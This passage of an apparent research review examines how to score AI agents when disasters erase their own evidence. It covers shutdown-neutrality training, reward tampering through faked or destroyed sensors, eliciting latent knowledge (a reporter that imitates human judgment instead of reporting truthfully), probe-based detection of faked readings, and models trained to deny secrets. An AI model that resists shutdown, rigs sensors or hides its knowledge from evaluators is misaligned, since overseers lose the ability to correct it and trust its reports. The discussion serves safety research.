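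Thornley answers this kind of objection by saying that the tax dodger would rather be free and poorer than rich and in jail, whereas a neutral agent has no such preference between histories of different lengths. That defends the agent's consistency, but its owner may still want the extra coins. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, concede that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but they don't use that measure because an agent that maximised it would prefer longer histories and might resist shutdown.

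Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first trained simple agents to be neutral, also in grid worlds. The agent faces the same situation repeatedly without remembering its earlier choices, and earns less for repeating a length. The reward for a coin worth *c* is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of available lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect at this length. With two lengths and λ = 0.9, choosing the same length again in the second round multiplies the reward by 0.95, and switching multiplies it by 1.05. The agent can't alternate deliberately because it has no memory, so the best it can do is choose at random.

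Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks this way and tested them on new grids. The networks collected about 75% of the coins available at their chosen length, 11% to 18% more than networks with an ordinary reward. Their neutrality was 0.75 to 0.77, on a scale where 1 means choosing each of two lengths half the time. A language model answering multiple-choice questions about similar grids scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

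Later experiments from *Towards Shutdownable Agents* come closer to the real concern by testing whether language models will give something up to influence when shutdown happens. Training lowered the average probability of this from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. In theory, a fully neutral agent would never do this, so both models still fell well short of full neutrality.

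### Neutrality and aversion

Neutrality removes an agent's motive to end measurement for its own sake, but it doesn't give the agent a motive to avoid actions that end measurement as a side effect. People want this indifference when an engineer switches off a healthy machine, because the machine shouldn't resist being switched off to save the hours it would lose. In an explosion, however, the lost hours are part of the damage, and neutrality gives the agent no reason to avoid losing them.

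Suppose the compensating reward applies whenever observations stop, not just when the off switch is used. The machine that earns 0.7 an hour still scores 70 over 100 hours. Another machine earns 0.71 an hour and explodes after ten hours, having earned 7.1. It receives the other 63.9 as compensation, so its score is higher, at 71.

So the definition of shutdown matters a great deal. Thornley defines it as the arrival of a specific signal, so that a robot still takes care not to be run over. In one example, crossing a busy road gives the robot a 50% chance of earning 4 and a 50% chance of earning nothing, while waiting earns 3 for certain. Shutdown comes at step five either way, so both actions have the same length. The robot therefore compares their average earnings across all outcomes, which are 2 for crossing and 3 for waiting, and it waits.

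The choice between Gamble and Careful also depends on how an ending is defined. Suppose Careful has a small chance of losing its report, so a report could arrive or be lost under either plan. If any loss of a report counts as an ending and the evaluator gives every missing report the same value, Gamble is better when a report arrives and equal when none does, so a neutral agent chooses Gamble. If only the off signal counts, neither plan involves an ending, and the agent chooses Careful because its value is 0.7, compared with 0.54 for Gamble. But the 0.54 includes a value of 0 for the disasters, which doesn't follow from neutrality.

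An agent could be neutral about the off signal and averse to disasters if its designers kept the two separate. They would have to send the signal through a channel that the agent couldn't trigger and assign disasters a low value before the agent acted. Thornley's reply about theft depends on people being able to correct a missing value afterwards. They can do that after a theft by noticing the missing money and retraining the agent, but not after an explosion that kills them.

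## Rewarding the inferred state of the world instead of the report

An evaluator could also score the state of the world that the predictor infers, whether or not anyone would observe it, instead of the report. A model that correctly forecasts a blank screen after an explosion may contain some representation of the explosion. If the evaluator could read that representation, it could judge the action even if the explosion would destroy the camera.

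Write *s* for a possible state of the world, *b*(*s* | *a*) for the probability that the predictor gives that state after action *a*, and *u*(*s*) for the state's true value. The score is then

score(*a*) = Σ*s* *b*(*s* | *a*) × *u*(*s*)

The score does not use *O*, *M* or *r*. If the probabilities are right, it equals the true average, so Outage gets 0.8, Careful 0.7, Gamble 0.54 and Fake 0. No earlier rule ranks Fake correctly. The predictor presumably has to take the rigged sensors into account to forecast Fake's perfect readings after a disaster, so it has the information that the readings hide.

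The designer no longer chooses a value for silence, but the predictor's beliefs still imply one. Let *v* be the predictor's estimate of the average value of a plan's silent runs. Gamble then scores 0.54 + 0.4*v* and Outage scores 0.4 + 0.5*v*. These are the formulas for a fixed constant, except that *v* can differ between plans. It should be 0 for Gamble and 0.8 for Outage. If the predictor estimates that Gamble's silent runs went as well as the others, *v* is 0.9 and Gamble scores 0.9, as if the evaluator had averaged only the surviving runs. So the proposal works only if something makes the beliefs about silent runs accurate.

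### Beliefs that later observations can correct

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) analyse this kind of score, which they call *belief-based rewards* and credit to Bill Hibbard. Their example is a grid where an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special square, like taping a small picture to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by covering the whole view with fakes and then going to the goal area.

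To plan, such an agent needs a summary of its history that is good enough to predict what it will see next. This summary, the belief state *B*, satisfies

P(later observations | history, policy) = P(later observations | *B*, policy)

A belief-based reward depends on *B* instead of the latest picture. In the grid, trying to add a fifth fake removes all of them, and the agent sees the real squares again. A predictor that had lost track of the real diamonds would then make bad forecasts. Training therefore favours a predictor that keeps track of them while the fakes cover the lens, and the reward can use that information.

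Everitt and colleagues state a condition on this argument. Representing progress on the task helps a predictor trained on observations only if some possible later observation would reveal that progress. The observation can be indirect, as in Friedl and colleagues' example of Neptune. Astronomers worked out Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle first saw it through a telescope in 1846. Anyone who wanted to predict the orbit of Uranus accurately therefore had a reason to believe that Neptune existed.

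The agent also mustn't gain by changing its own beliefs. Suppose one version of the predictor stores 90% confidence that the plant is intact as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no motive to influence its future predictor if it judges every imagined future with its current predictor and plans as if it will keep that predictor. This result assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the predictor affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the belief states correctly, or the agent can seek out states that the function misinterprets.

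### A silence that never ends

The condition fails for Gamble. Suppose two predictors both forecast a 40% chance that the readings stop. After they stop, the first gives a 99% probability that the plant is in ruins, and the second gives 1%. Training penalises each forecast by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the predictor gave to what it observed next. If the sensors are gone for good, every later observation is blank. Both predictors forecast this with certainty, so both get a penalty of 0 at every later step. More data wouldn't separate them, since they make the same forecasts about observations.

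Suppose engineers install a new camera after one silent run in a hundred, and it shows the ruins. The first predictor's penalty is then −ln 0.99 = 0.01, and the second's is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. Averaged over all silent runs, the difference is about 0.046 per run, which is small but favours the correct belief over enough runs. If they never install one, there is no difference.

So a predictor can learn from a temporary outage, though not a permanent one, what happens while nobody is watching. But it may learn the wrong thing if repairs are selective. Suppose engineers restore the link after every harmless fault like Outage's and never after an explosion. Then the plant is fine every time the picture comes back. A predictor that generalises from this to all silences would value Gamble's silent runs at about 0.8, which gives Gamble a score of 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. Positivity fails here because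 nobody ever sees the plant after an explosion.

Learning what makes the readings stop does help the predictor. If rising pressure comes before every blank screen, tracking the pressure improves the forecast. But the forecast is equally good whether high pressure bursts the reactor or trips a switch that harmlessly disconnects the cameras. Only observations from elsewhere could favour one explanation over the other.

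This gap is easy to see in a design that Christiano and colleagues describe for the SmartVault's predictor. The model estimates the hidden situation from the earlier footage and the proposed commands, then estimates it again using the later footage as well. Training penalises differences between the two estimates and errors in reproducing the footage. When the later footage is blank, the second estimate can correct the first only about whether the screen went dark.

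The belief may still be correct, because a predictor may apply what it learned from explosions that other cameras survived. But then the correct belief comes from generalisation, and the silent runs never test it.

Everitt and colleagues suggest giving reward only when the history makes it clear that the agent has completed the task. This would encourage the agent to keep the evidence. For the four plans, however, it means scoring silent runs as 0, so Outage gets 0.4 again and scores below Careful.

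### Getting the belief out

An evaluator can't use a predictor's correct belief if nobody can read it. This is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). In the SmartVault, a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor has to account for the picture to forecast the footage, but a person approves the plan because the forecast footage looks perfect.

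Christiano and colleagues first consider attaching a second output to the predictor, the *reporter*, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can tell what happened. The hope is that it will also answer correctly in hard cases. But two very different reporters give the same answers in training:

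- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the world and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the commands, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

In a hard case, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Training may produce either one. If the people who label the easy cases make predictable mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better, because it reproduces them.

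A preference for simple models doesn't reliably favour the direct translator over the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. They imagine people who see only rough counts of living cells and know objects such as "a thing that moves diagonally". A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern's. A human simulator needs only the people's rough rules, which grow more slowly, so it is simpler for large enough objects. Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising slow reporters and reporters that rely on quantities the predictor computes late, close to the finished footage, but they find ways for each method to fail.

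Friedl and colleagues proved a theorem about this problem. Suppose the evaluator marks every training answer correctly but would make mistakes in some situations outside the training data. If the training method has no preference among agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. For example, an engineer may label simple programs perfectly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. A model that learned to find bugs and a model that learned to predict the engineer's labels would get the same marks in training. If the evaluator instead makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable agent ends up predicting the evaluator's verdict.

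The theorem concerns training that depends only on the agent's behaviour. It doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings or favour honest models in some other way, but the paper doesn't propose one.

Its definition of honesty also has to change before an evaluator can use it for scoring. An answer counts as honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. Gamble's most probable outcome, at 60%, is the good result, so an honest answer to "What will happen?" is a result worth 0.9. An evaluator that scores this answer will rank Gamble above Careful. To avoid this, the evaluator has to ask for the probability of every outcome, including the 40% chance of a disaster.

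### A deceived camera and a destroyed one

Faking readings and destroying sensors both hide a disaster, but they leave the predictor with different evidence. A camera with a faked view keeps producing footage, and the predictor needs some knowledge of the deception to forecast that footage in detail. For example, if the thief's picture doesn't cover the whole view, the predictor has to know where the picture's edges are. The predictor can easily forecast the blank output of a destroyed camera without knowing anything about the room.

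The human simulator also behaves differently in the two cases. It gives Fake a score of 1, because a convincing fake fools the person the simulator imitates. A blank screen doesn't convince anyone that all is well, so the simulator gives whatever score a person would guess, which makes it another missing-report rule. The table shows its scores for a person who guesses 0.5 from any blank screen, alongside the scores from two honest reporters attached to different predictors.

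| Plan | Honest reporter, correct beliefs | Honest reporter, predictor assumes silent runs went like the rest | Human simulator, person guesses 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gamble | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Outage | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Fake | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column would remain a problem even with a complete solution to ELK. The reporter honestly reports a false belief, so Gamble ranks first. Friedl and colleagues prove that a capable enough agent's honest answers are also true, but only if the agent is in a position to guess the answer correctly. Training on runs in which observations stop permanently may never put it in that position.

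The usual account of what a model "knows" supports the same conclusion. An essay called *core assumptions of elk* quotes the working criteria of the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report. Among other things, the fact must have observable effects, and some feature of the model's computation must track the fact and lower the training loss by doing so. The thief's picture can meet these criteria. The state of a plant after its last sensor burns does not, because it has no effect on later readings. The Center offers the criteria as strong signs of knowledge, not as necessary conditions, so a model could still know about the plant. But a method guaranteed to produce honest answers only where the criteria hold would provide no guarantee for Gamble's silent runs.

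The essay argues that ELK is solvable only if people and the predictor find a concept such as "diamond" useful for roughly the same reasons. It gives the example of tracking the footballer Messi, either with a hidden GPS device or by following news on the internet. The first method works because people move continuously, and the second because the internet is full of facts about Messi's life and tournaments. Two predictors could likewise agree about a plant while its sensors work, but rely on such different clues that only one still has usable clues after the sensors fail.

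### Early experiments on faked readings

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on detecting this kind of deception in language models. They used four datasets, one of which was their vault programs. Each example describes a situation and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether something good happened. In a small *trusted* set, the measurements always match the truth. In a larger *untrusted* set, some examples are fake positives, where the measurements indicate a good outcome but the actual outcome is bad. The researchers knew the truth about the untrusted examples but withheld it from the detection methods.

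| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Training examples | Accuracy in predicting single measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Is the diamond still there? | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 0.97 |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it really make the money? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 3,825 | 0.92 |
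| Rewritten texts | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | Three features that the rewriting should add if it did | 5,313 | 0.84 |
| Short programs | Is the program correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | 113,560 | 0.77 |

The last column shows how often the model ranked a random good measurement above a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers scored the detection methods similarly, by how often each ranked a real positive above a fake one.

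They started with models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters, trained them to predict the measurements, and then tried to find out what else the models had learned. Most of the methods use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity:

- One probe learned to recognise examples where the measurements disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering often fools some sensors and not others.
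- Another learned to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes would look stranger than genuine successes.
- A third learned from the trusted set after the researchers had erased the signal for "all measurements are good", which is the same for real and fake positives.
- A method without a separate probe left some untrusted examples out of the training for the overall verdict, so that the model would be less likely to base the verdict on signs of tampering.

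On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines. The paper describes them in one place as almost matching a classifier trained on the true answers and in another as not coming close to it. On the stories, the three probes described above beat the baselines but fell well short of that classifier, which was almost perfect. Some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, rating the fakes above the real successes. The first two probes helped somewhat on the rewritten texts. On the short programs, no method beat the simplest baselines.

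Roger and colleagues point out that the last two datasets contain no cases where a failed attempt leaves strong evidence. They couldn't tell whether this or a deeper weakness caused the methods to fail. They also didn't search for fakes that would escape detection, as a planner would. If one fake in twenty passes a detector, a search that considers a hundred fakes will find about five that pass.

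### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tested larger language models, mostly on knowledge about themselves or their conversations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers tested several ways of helping an auditor, itself a language model, guess the secret. The most effective were *prefill attacks*, which don't require access to the model's internal activity. The auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply and lets the model continue.

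This shows that an auditor may still uncover a model's secret after the model denies having one. But the researchers had given the model the secret themselves, so they knew there was something to find and could check each guess. With a burnt-out plant, an auditor who gets no clear answer can't tell whether the model is hiding a belief or never formed one.

Two papers from 2026 measured the gap between registering interference and reporting it. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered models' answers while they were still writing them. All 19 models assigned lower probabilities to the words after the change, so the change had registered. Yet almost none could identify what had happened. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to an innocent cause, such as a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question. Larger models weren't clearly better at noticing.

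*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) edited conversation histories and asked models to continue them. Every model mentioned tampering in under 1% of its continuations, even those that could detect the edits when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the strongest signal when asked, but it wasn't noticeably more likely than the others to mention tampering unprompted. An evaluator who relies on a model's beliefs therefore has to ask about tampering every time, because a model that can detect it may not mention it.

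### Tests with no sensors left

In these experiments, the evidence always arrives. Every example in the four tampering datasets has a complete set of measurements, and the newer tests give the model the altered text. The experiments are relevant to Fake, where the readings arrive but are wrong. None of them covers a case like Gamble, where every sensor is permanently lost and the model has to form a belief that no later reading will correct.

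The best clue in the early experiments was disagreement between sensors, which the first probe learns from. That clue would also be missing here, because sensors that all burn together don't disagree. Partial failures could provide a clue instead. If some explosions destroy two cameras out of three, the third shows what may have happened when two cameras go blank, and a probe might extend this to cases where all three do. It isn't known whether it would do so correctly.

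The vault programs would make a direct test fairly easy. A researcher could make some of them crash before printing anything, both with the diamond in place and with it gone, and train a model to predict the output, including when there is none. In a chosen share of the crashed programs, a later line would print the vault's contents, like a repaired camera. The researcher can always inspect the vault, so a probe's answers about the programs that never print would be easy to check. If the argument about training signals is right, those answers should get worse as the share of repaired programs falls to zero, unless the model can infer the diamond's fate from what it learned elsewhere. A model trained on ordinary code has already learned that a command to remove an item leaves the list without it, so it might do well even with no repairs.

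## How a predictor can learn about disasters that leave no record

Every rule that ranks Gamble correctly depends on knowing how often Gamble ends in disaster. For example, scoring silence as 0 puts Gamble below Careful only if the predictor assigns disaster a probability above 22%. But if a disaster destroys every record of itself, the predictor's data contain only runs that went well, and it has to get the probability from another source.

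### An agent that has never died

Suppose a predictor initially assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that Gamble ends in disaster 40% of the time, and 10% to the hypothesis that it never does. The operators run Gamble several times without a disaster. Each safe run multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.6, the chance of a safe run if that hypothesis is true.

| Runs survived | Belief that Gamble is dangerous | Estimated chance of disaster on the next run | Gamble's score, with silence worth 0 |
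|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 36% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 76% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 54% | 22% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 0.88 |

After four successes, Gamble scores higher than Careful. Only a disaster could have provided evidence against Gamble, and the predictor wouldn't have survived it.

Martin and colleagues proved that the same thing happens to the idealised agent AIXI. Their Theorem 10 compares AIXI's belief in its true, risky environment with its belief in the normalised version, where it makes the same observations but can never die. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the ratio of the first belief to the second by

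1 − (true chance of death at that step)

which is the 0.6 in the example. So the ratio never rises, and it falls fastest when the agent has just lived through the greatest danger.

Under Theorem 11, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying tends to zero along the sequence of actions it actually takes, however risky the environment is. The same holds in a safe environment under Theorem 9, so in the long run the estimate no longer distinguishes a safe environment from a risky one that AIXI has survived by luck. Theorem 11 requires the environment to be computable and relies on AIXI's starting beliefs, which favour simpler programs. An agent that faces a constant risk will almost certainly die eventually, so in that case the theorem describes only the rare agents that survive forever.

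The agent's estimate of the danger can stay high for actions it hasn't tried. In an example from Martin and colleagues, one action is always safe and the other is to jump off a cliff. Because AIXI never jumps, the risky environment and its normalised version predict exactly the same observations, and AIXI's belief in the danger never fades. But that belief is still the one AIXI started with, untested by experience, so it could just as easily be far too low.

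The predictor's reasoning in the table is sound, though it looks strange. If 900 of 1,000 plants are dangerous and 100 are harmless, then after four runs each, about 117 of the dangerous plants and all 100 harmless ones are still standing. A surviving plant therefore has a 54% chance of being dangerous, which matches the predictor's estimate.

### Training records collected from survivors

A predictor trained on other people's records can be badly wrong. Suppose its data consist of 60 successful runs of Gamble. What it can infer from them depends on how they were collected. The table covers the case where no report goes missing for harmless reasons.

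| How the records arose | Chance of this if Gamble is dangerous | Chance of this if it is harmless | What the predictor should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant made 60 runs in a row and survived them all | About 1 in 20 trillion | 100% | Gamble is almost certainly harmless |
| A company kept opening plants until 60 had reported | 100% | 100% | Nothing |
| A company opened 100 plants, and 60 reported | 8% | 0% | Gamble is dangerous |

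The 60 records could be identical in all three cases. A predictor that treats the second case like the first will predict with near certainty that Gamble is harmless, even though it has no evidence. A list of the runs that started would reveal the third case.

Milder accidents can also help. Suppose accidents happen in half of all runs, and one accident in ten leaves the plant and its records intact. Of the runs that report, only 1 in 11 will show an accident. If *f* is that share and *q* is the chance that the records survive an accident, the true accident rate is

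*f* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

which here gives 1 in 2. The evaluator has to know *q*, though, and the surviving records don't contain it. An engineer might estimate it from the strength of the walls, or from accidents that other cameras filmed.

### Does humanity's survival count as evidence?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that a similar bias affects estimates of natural risks. Geologists can count past asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, but they could never find one that wiped out all life, because nobody would exist to find it. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of histories that nobody could observe. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people who rely on observed frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that destroy observers.

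The paper's main example uses the same numbers as the plant example. If a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods and humanity survives one eruption in ten, the survivors should expect to find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times the rate in their record.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but rejects the conclusion because it doesn't count people's survival as evidence. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which people survived. The table compares eruption rates of 1 in 2 and 1 in 11.

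| Evidence | Rate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | 1 in 2 | 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues' factor of 5.5 comes from the second row alone. The evidence as a whole supports the observed frequency, as a series of tosses would for someone estimating a coin's bias. The correction was right for the plants because the number of reports gave no information about the danger.

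Thomas makes the same distinction with a study of diet. If a researcher selects ten centenarians who eat Mediterranean food, none of them will have had a fatal heart attack, whatever the food does. If the researcher randomly chose ten young people who eat it and all of them reached 100, that would be good evidence that the food is healthy.

Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill can count the long survival of life on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological record. Unlike Jill, he could not have discovered that life on Earth had ended. Thomas argues that Jack can still draw the same conclusion, because beliefs should depend on the evidence people have, not on the evidence they could have had.

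The argument relies on two disputable premises. The first is that Jack learns nothing about eruptions from "I am Jack" that Jill wouldn't learn from "I am Jill". The second is Thomas's view that people's confidence in an event should match its known chance in ordinary circumstances, when they know who they are. A critic could say that it should match earlier, before they know who they are. On that view, learning who one is favours worlds with fewer people. If one possible world contains 10 people and another contains 100, being a particular person is ten times more likely in the first. Since eruptions affect how many people ever live, the critic's estimate of the risk will differ from Thomas's. The critic's reasoning is a version of the *doomsday argument*, which holds that humanity is likely to end sooner than the ordinary evidence suggests.

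Thomas applies the same reasoning to two later estimates. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried in 2019 that humans had to survive for a long time before they could study their own past, so their survival might show nothing about the risk of extinction. Thomas replies that humanity's 200,000 years of survival are evidence, and that they support an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million per year about a million times more strongly than a rate of 7 in 100,000. Tegmark and Bostrom tried in 2005 to avoid the shadow by using only the fact that the Earth formed late in the history of the universe. They concluded, with 95% confidence, that events capable of destroying everything in the Earth's neighbourhood happen less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas's method, which also counts survival, lowers that limit to once every 4.5 billion years.

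Even if Thomas is right, it takes many safe trials to rule out a small risk. After 100 safe trials, a 3% risk per trial is still barely plausible, because at that risk the chance of surviving all 100 is about 5%. Lowering this upper limit to one in a million takes about three million safe trials. Survival is also evidence only about risks already taken, so four billion years of life on Earth are little evidence about the safety of a reactor that nobody has switched on.

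### Why nobody can grade a forecast of extinction

If the records can't supply the probability, an evaluator could ask people to estimate it. The usual way to get honest, careful forecasts is to pay for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, like the one in Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle design. For example, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of *p* might receive 1 − *p*² if it doesn't happen and 1 − (1 − *p*)² if it does. But if the event is human extinction, nobody can make the second payment. For a forecaster who believes that the chance is 10%, the expected payment is

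0.9 × (1 − *p*²)

which is highest at *p* = 0. Forecasters do best by denying the risk whatever they believe, just as the oracle did best by ignoring explosions that destroyed its checker.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose paying forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. The organisers divide people with good track records into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

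Other strategies can be stable too. In one of Karger and colleagues' examples, three people forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if they all agree. They could agree on 500 million after careful modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on 0 without any work. If they all know that one of them always works hard, and they expect hard work to lead everyone to the same figure, only the careful answer is stable. The method can also discourage people from using information that the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding some fact, the whole team has only a 0.5% chance of missing it.

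In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as temperatures and oil prices, about a month ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of *superforecasters* (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments), and a third had no incentive to be accurate. Their median scores on the main measure (lower is better) were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, respectively. The first two groups were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used the whole range that people thought possible, prizes for accuracy worked slightly better than prizes for matching the panel.

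This is encouraging evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes, so the people predicting their forecasts were aiming at something tied to real outcomes. With extinction, neither group's forecasts are tied to outcomes in this way. If both groups learned about a danger from the same survivors' records, they would make the same mistake and be rewarded for agreeing.

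The largest attempt was a 2022 tournament in which 169 specialists and superforecasters estimated threats to humanity, with reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median superforecaster gave it 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. Reciprocal scoring penalises that error, but the error doesn't show that they were wrong about AI.

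Forecasters' records on shorter-term questions haven't settled the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examined 38 of the tournament's 172 questions after the answers were known. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

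### Letting the disaster happen in a simulation

An evaluator can avoid waiting for an outcome by judging the agent's decisions in simulated disasters, which leave the judge unharmed and the record intact. In the simplest version, training works like this:

1. Before each real episode, the designer runs the agent in every possible simulated environment. Each run produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did.
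2. A judge looks for catastrophes in the transcripts. If there is one, the designer adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, retrains the agent and returns to the first step. Ordinary episodes earn between 0 and 1.
3. Once the search finds no catastrophes, the agent goes through one real episode, in which it can't consult the judge. A single real catastrophe counts as total failure.

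If some policy never causes a catastrophe and the agent is able to learn it, the loop must eventually end, because each return to the first step gives the agent another example to learn from. A full search is difficult because the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of the episode. A practical version would replace the search with a second AI that plays the environment and earns a reward when it provokes a catastrophe. The agent would proceed to a real episode only after surviving a set number of games against this opponent, so its safety would depend on how good the opponent is at finding ways to cause a catastrophe.

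The full search doesn't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is. It includes an environment where running a plant's reactor hot causes explosions, and the agent has to behave acceptably there even if no real plant has ever exploded. But it also includes environments where the reactor explodes whatever the agent does.

That leads to a strong objection if the judge sees only the observations. For any observation the judge calls catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does, so no policy can pass. For example, if the judge calls a blank screen catastrophic, both Careful and Gamble fail in an environment where the camera cable is cut. If the judge accepts a blank screen, Gamble passes. The designer could exclude far-fetched environments, but deciding which are far-fetched requires some of the knowledge about probabilities that the search was supposed to make unnecessary.

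The judge can instead look at the decision. A transcript counts as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible choice given what it could have known, and should have been able to handle what it observed. An agent that ran the reactor hot despite a warning in the manual fails by this standard, while an agent whose cable broke passes. This is a weaker guarantee, because it covers only the catastrophes the agent could have foreseen. It also requires a judge who understands the action. A person may be able to judge a weak system, but a powerful one could take disastrous actions that look harmless to people. The judge would then have to be a team of people and AI systems more capable than the agent, and the people would still need honest answers from those systems.

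### Asking before doing something irreversible

The agent can also ask a judge what to do before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this can succeed. At each step, the agent sees an input and either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step. If that chance is 99.9% at each step, the agent has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

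The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's choices, so the method doesn't need a record of any disaster. The *regret* is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's.

The first result is that, in the worst case, if the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of steps, its regret tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. For example, suppose the range of possible inputs has 10,000 equal sections. In each one, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the next. An agent that has asked about 1,000 sections must guess in the other 9,000, and will be wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

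The agent can do much better under two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary problem without catastrophes. The other is *local generalisation*, which says that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′)

Here μ is the payoff, *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action for input *x*, and *L* is a fixed number. The negative example satisfies this assumption but violates the first because its safe actions follow no pattern.

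The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor for help and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the answer. Otherwise it picks a policy according to the weights and checks whether the mentor has ever taken the action that policy proposes in a similar situation. It takes the action if the mentor has, and asks for help if not. Weighting the policies this way keeps mistakes rare, and checking the mentor's past actions limits the harm from each mistake.

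Let *T* be the number of steps and *n* the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. For two possible actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Plaut and colleagues prove that

- regret shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1))
- the number of questions grows no faster than *T*^((4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2))

Both the regret and the share of steps with a question therefore tend to zero, but may do so very slowly. Over a million steps, the second formula gives questions in 10% of steps when *n* is 1 and 72% when *n* is 10. Halving the regret given by the first formula takes 8 times as many steps when *n* is 1 and about two million times as many when *n* is 10.

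This agent tries only to avoid catastrophe, which it might do by achieving nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn rewards, in a world where some steps can't be undone and nobody resets the world. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so an agent without help can't guarantee a good result.

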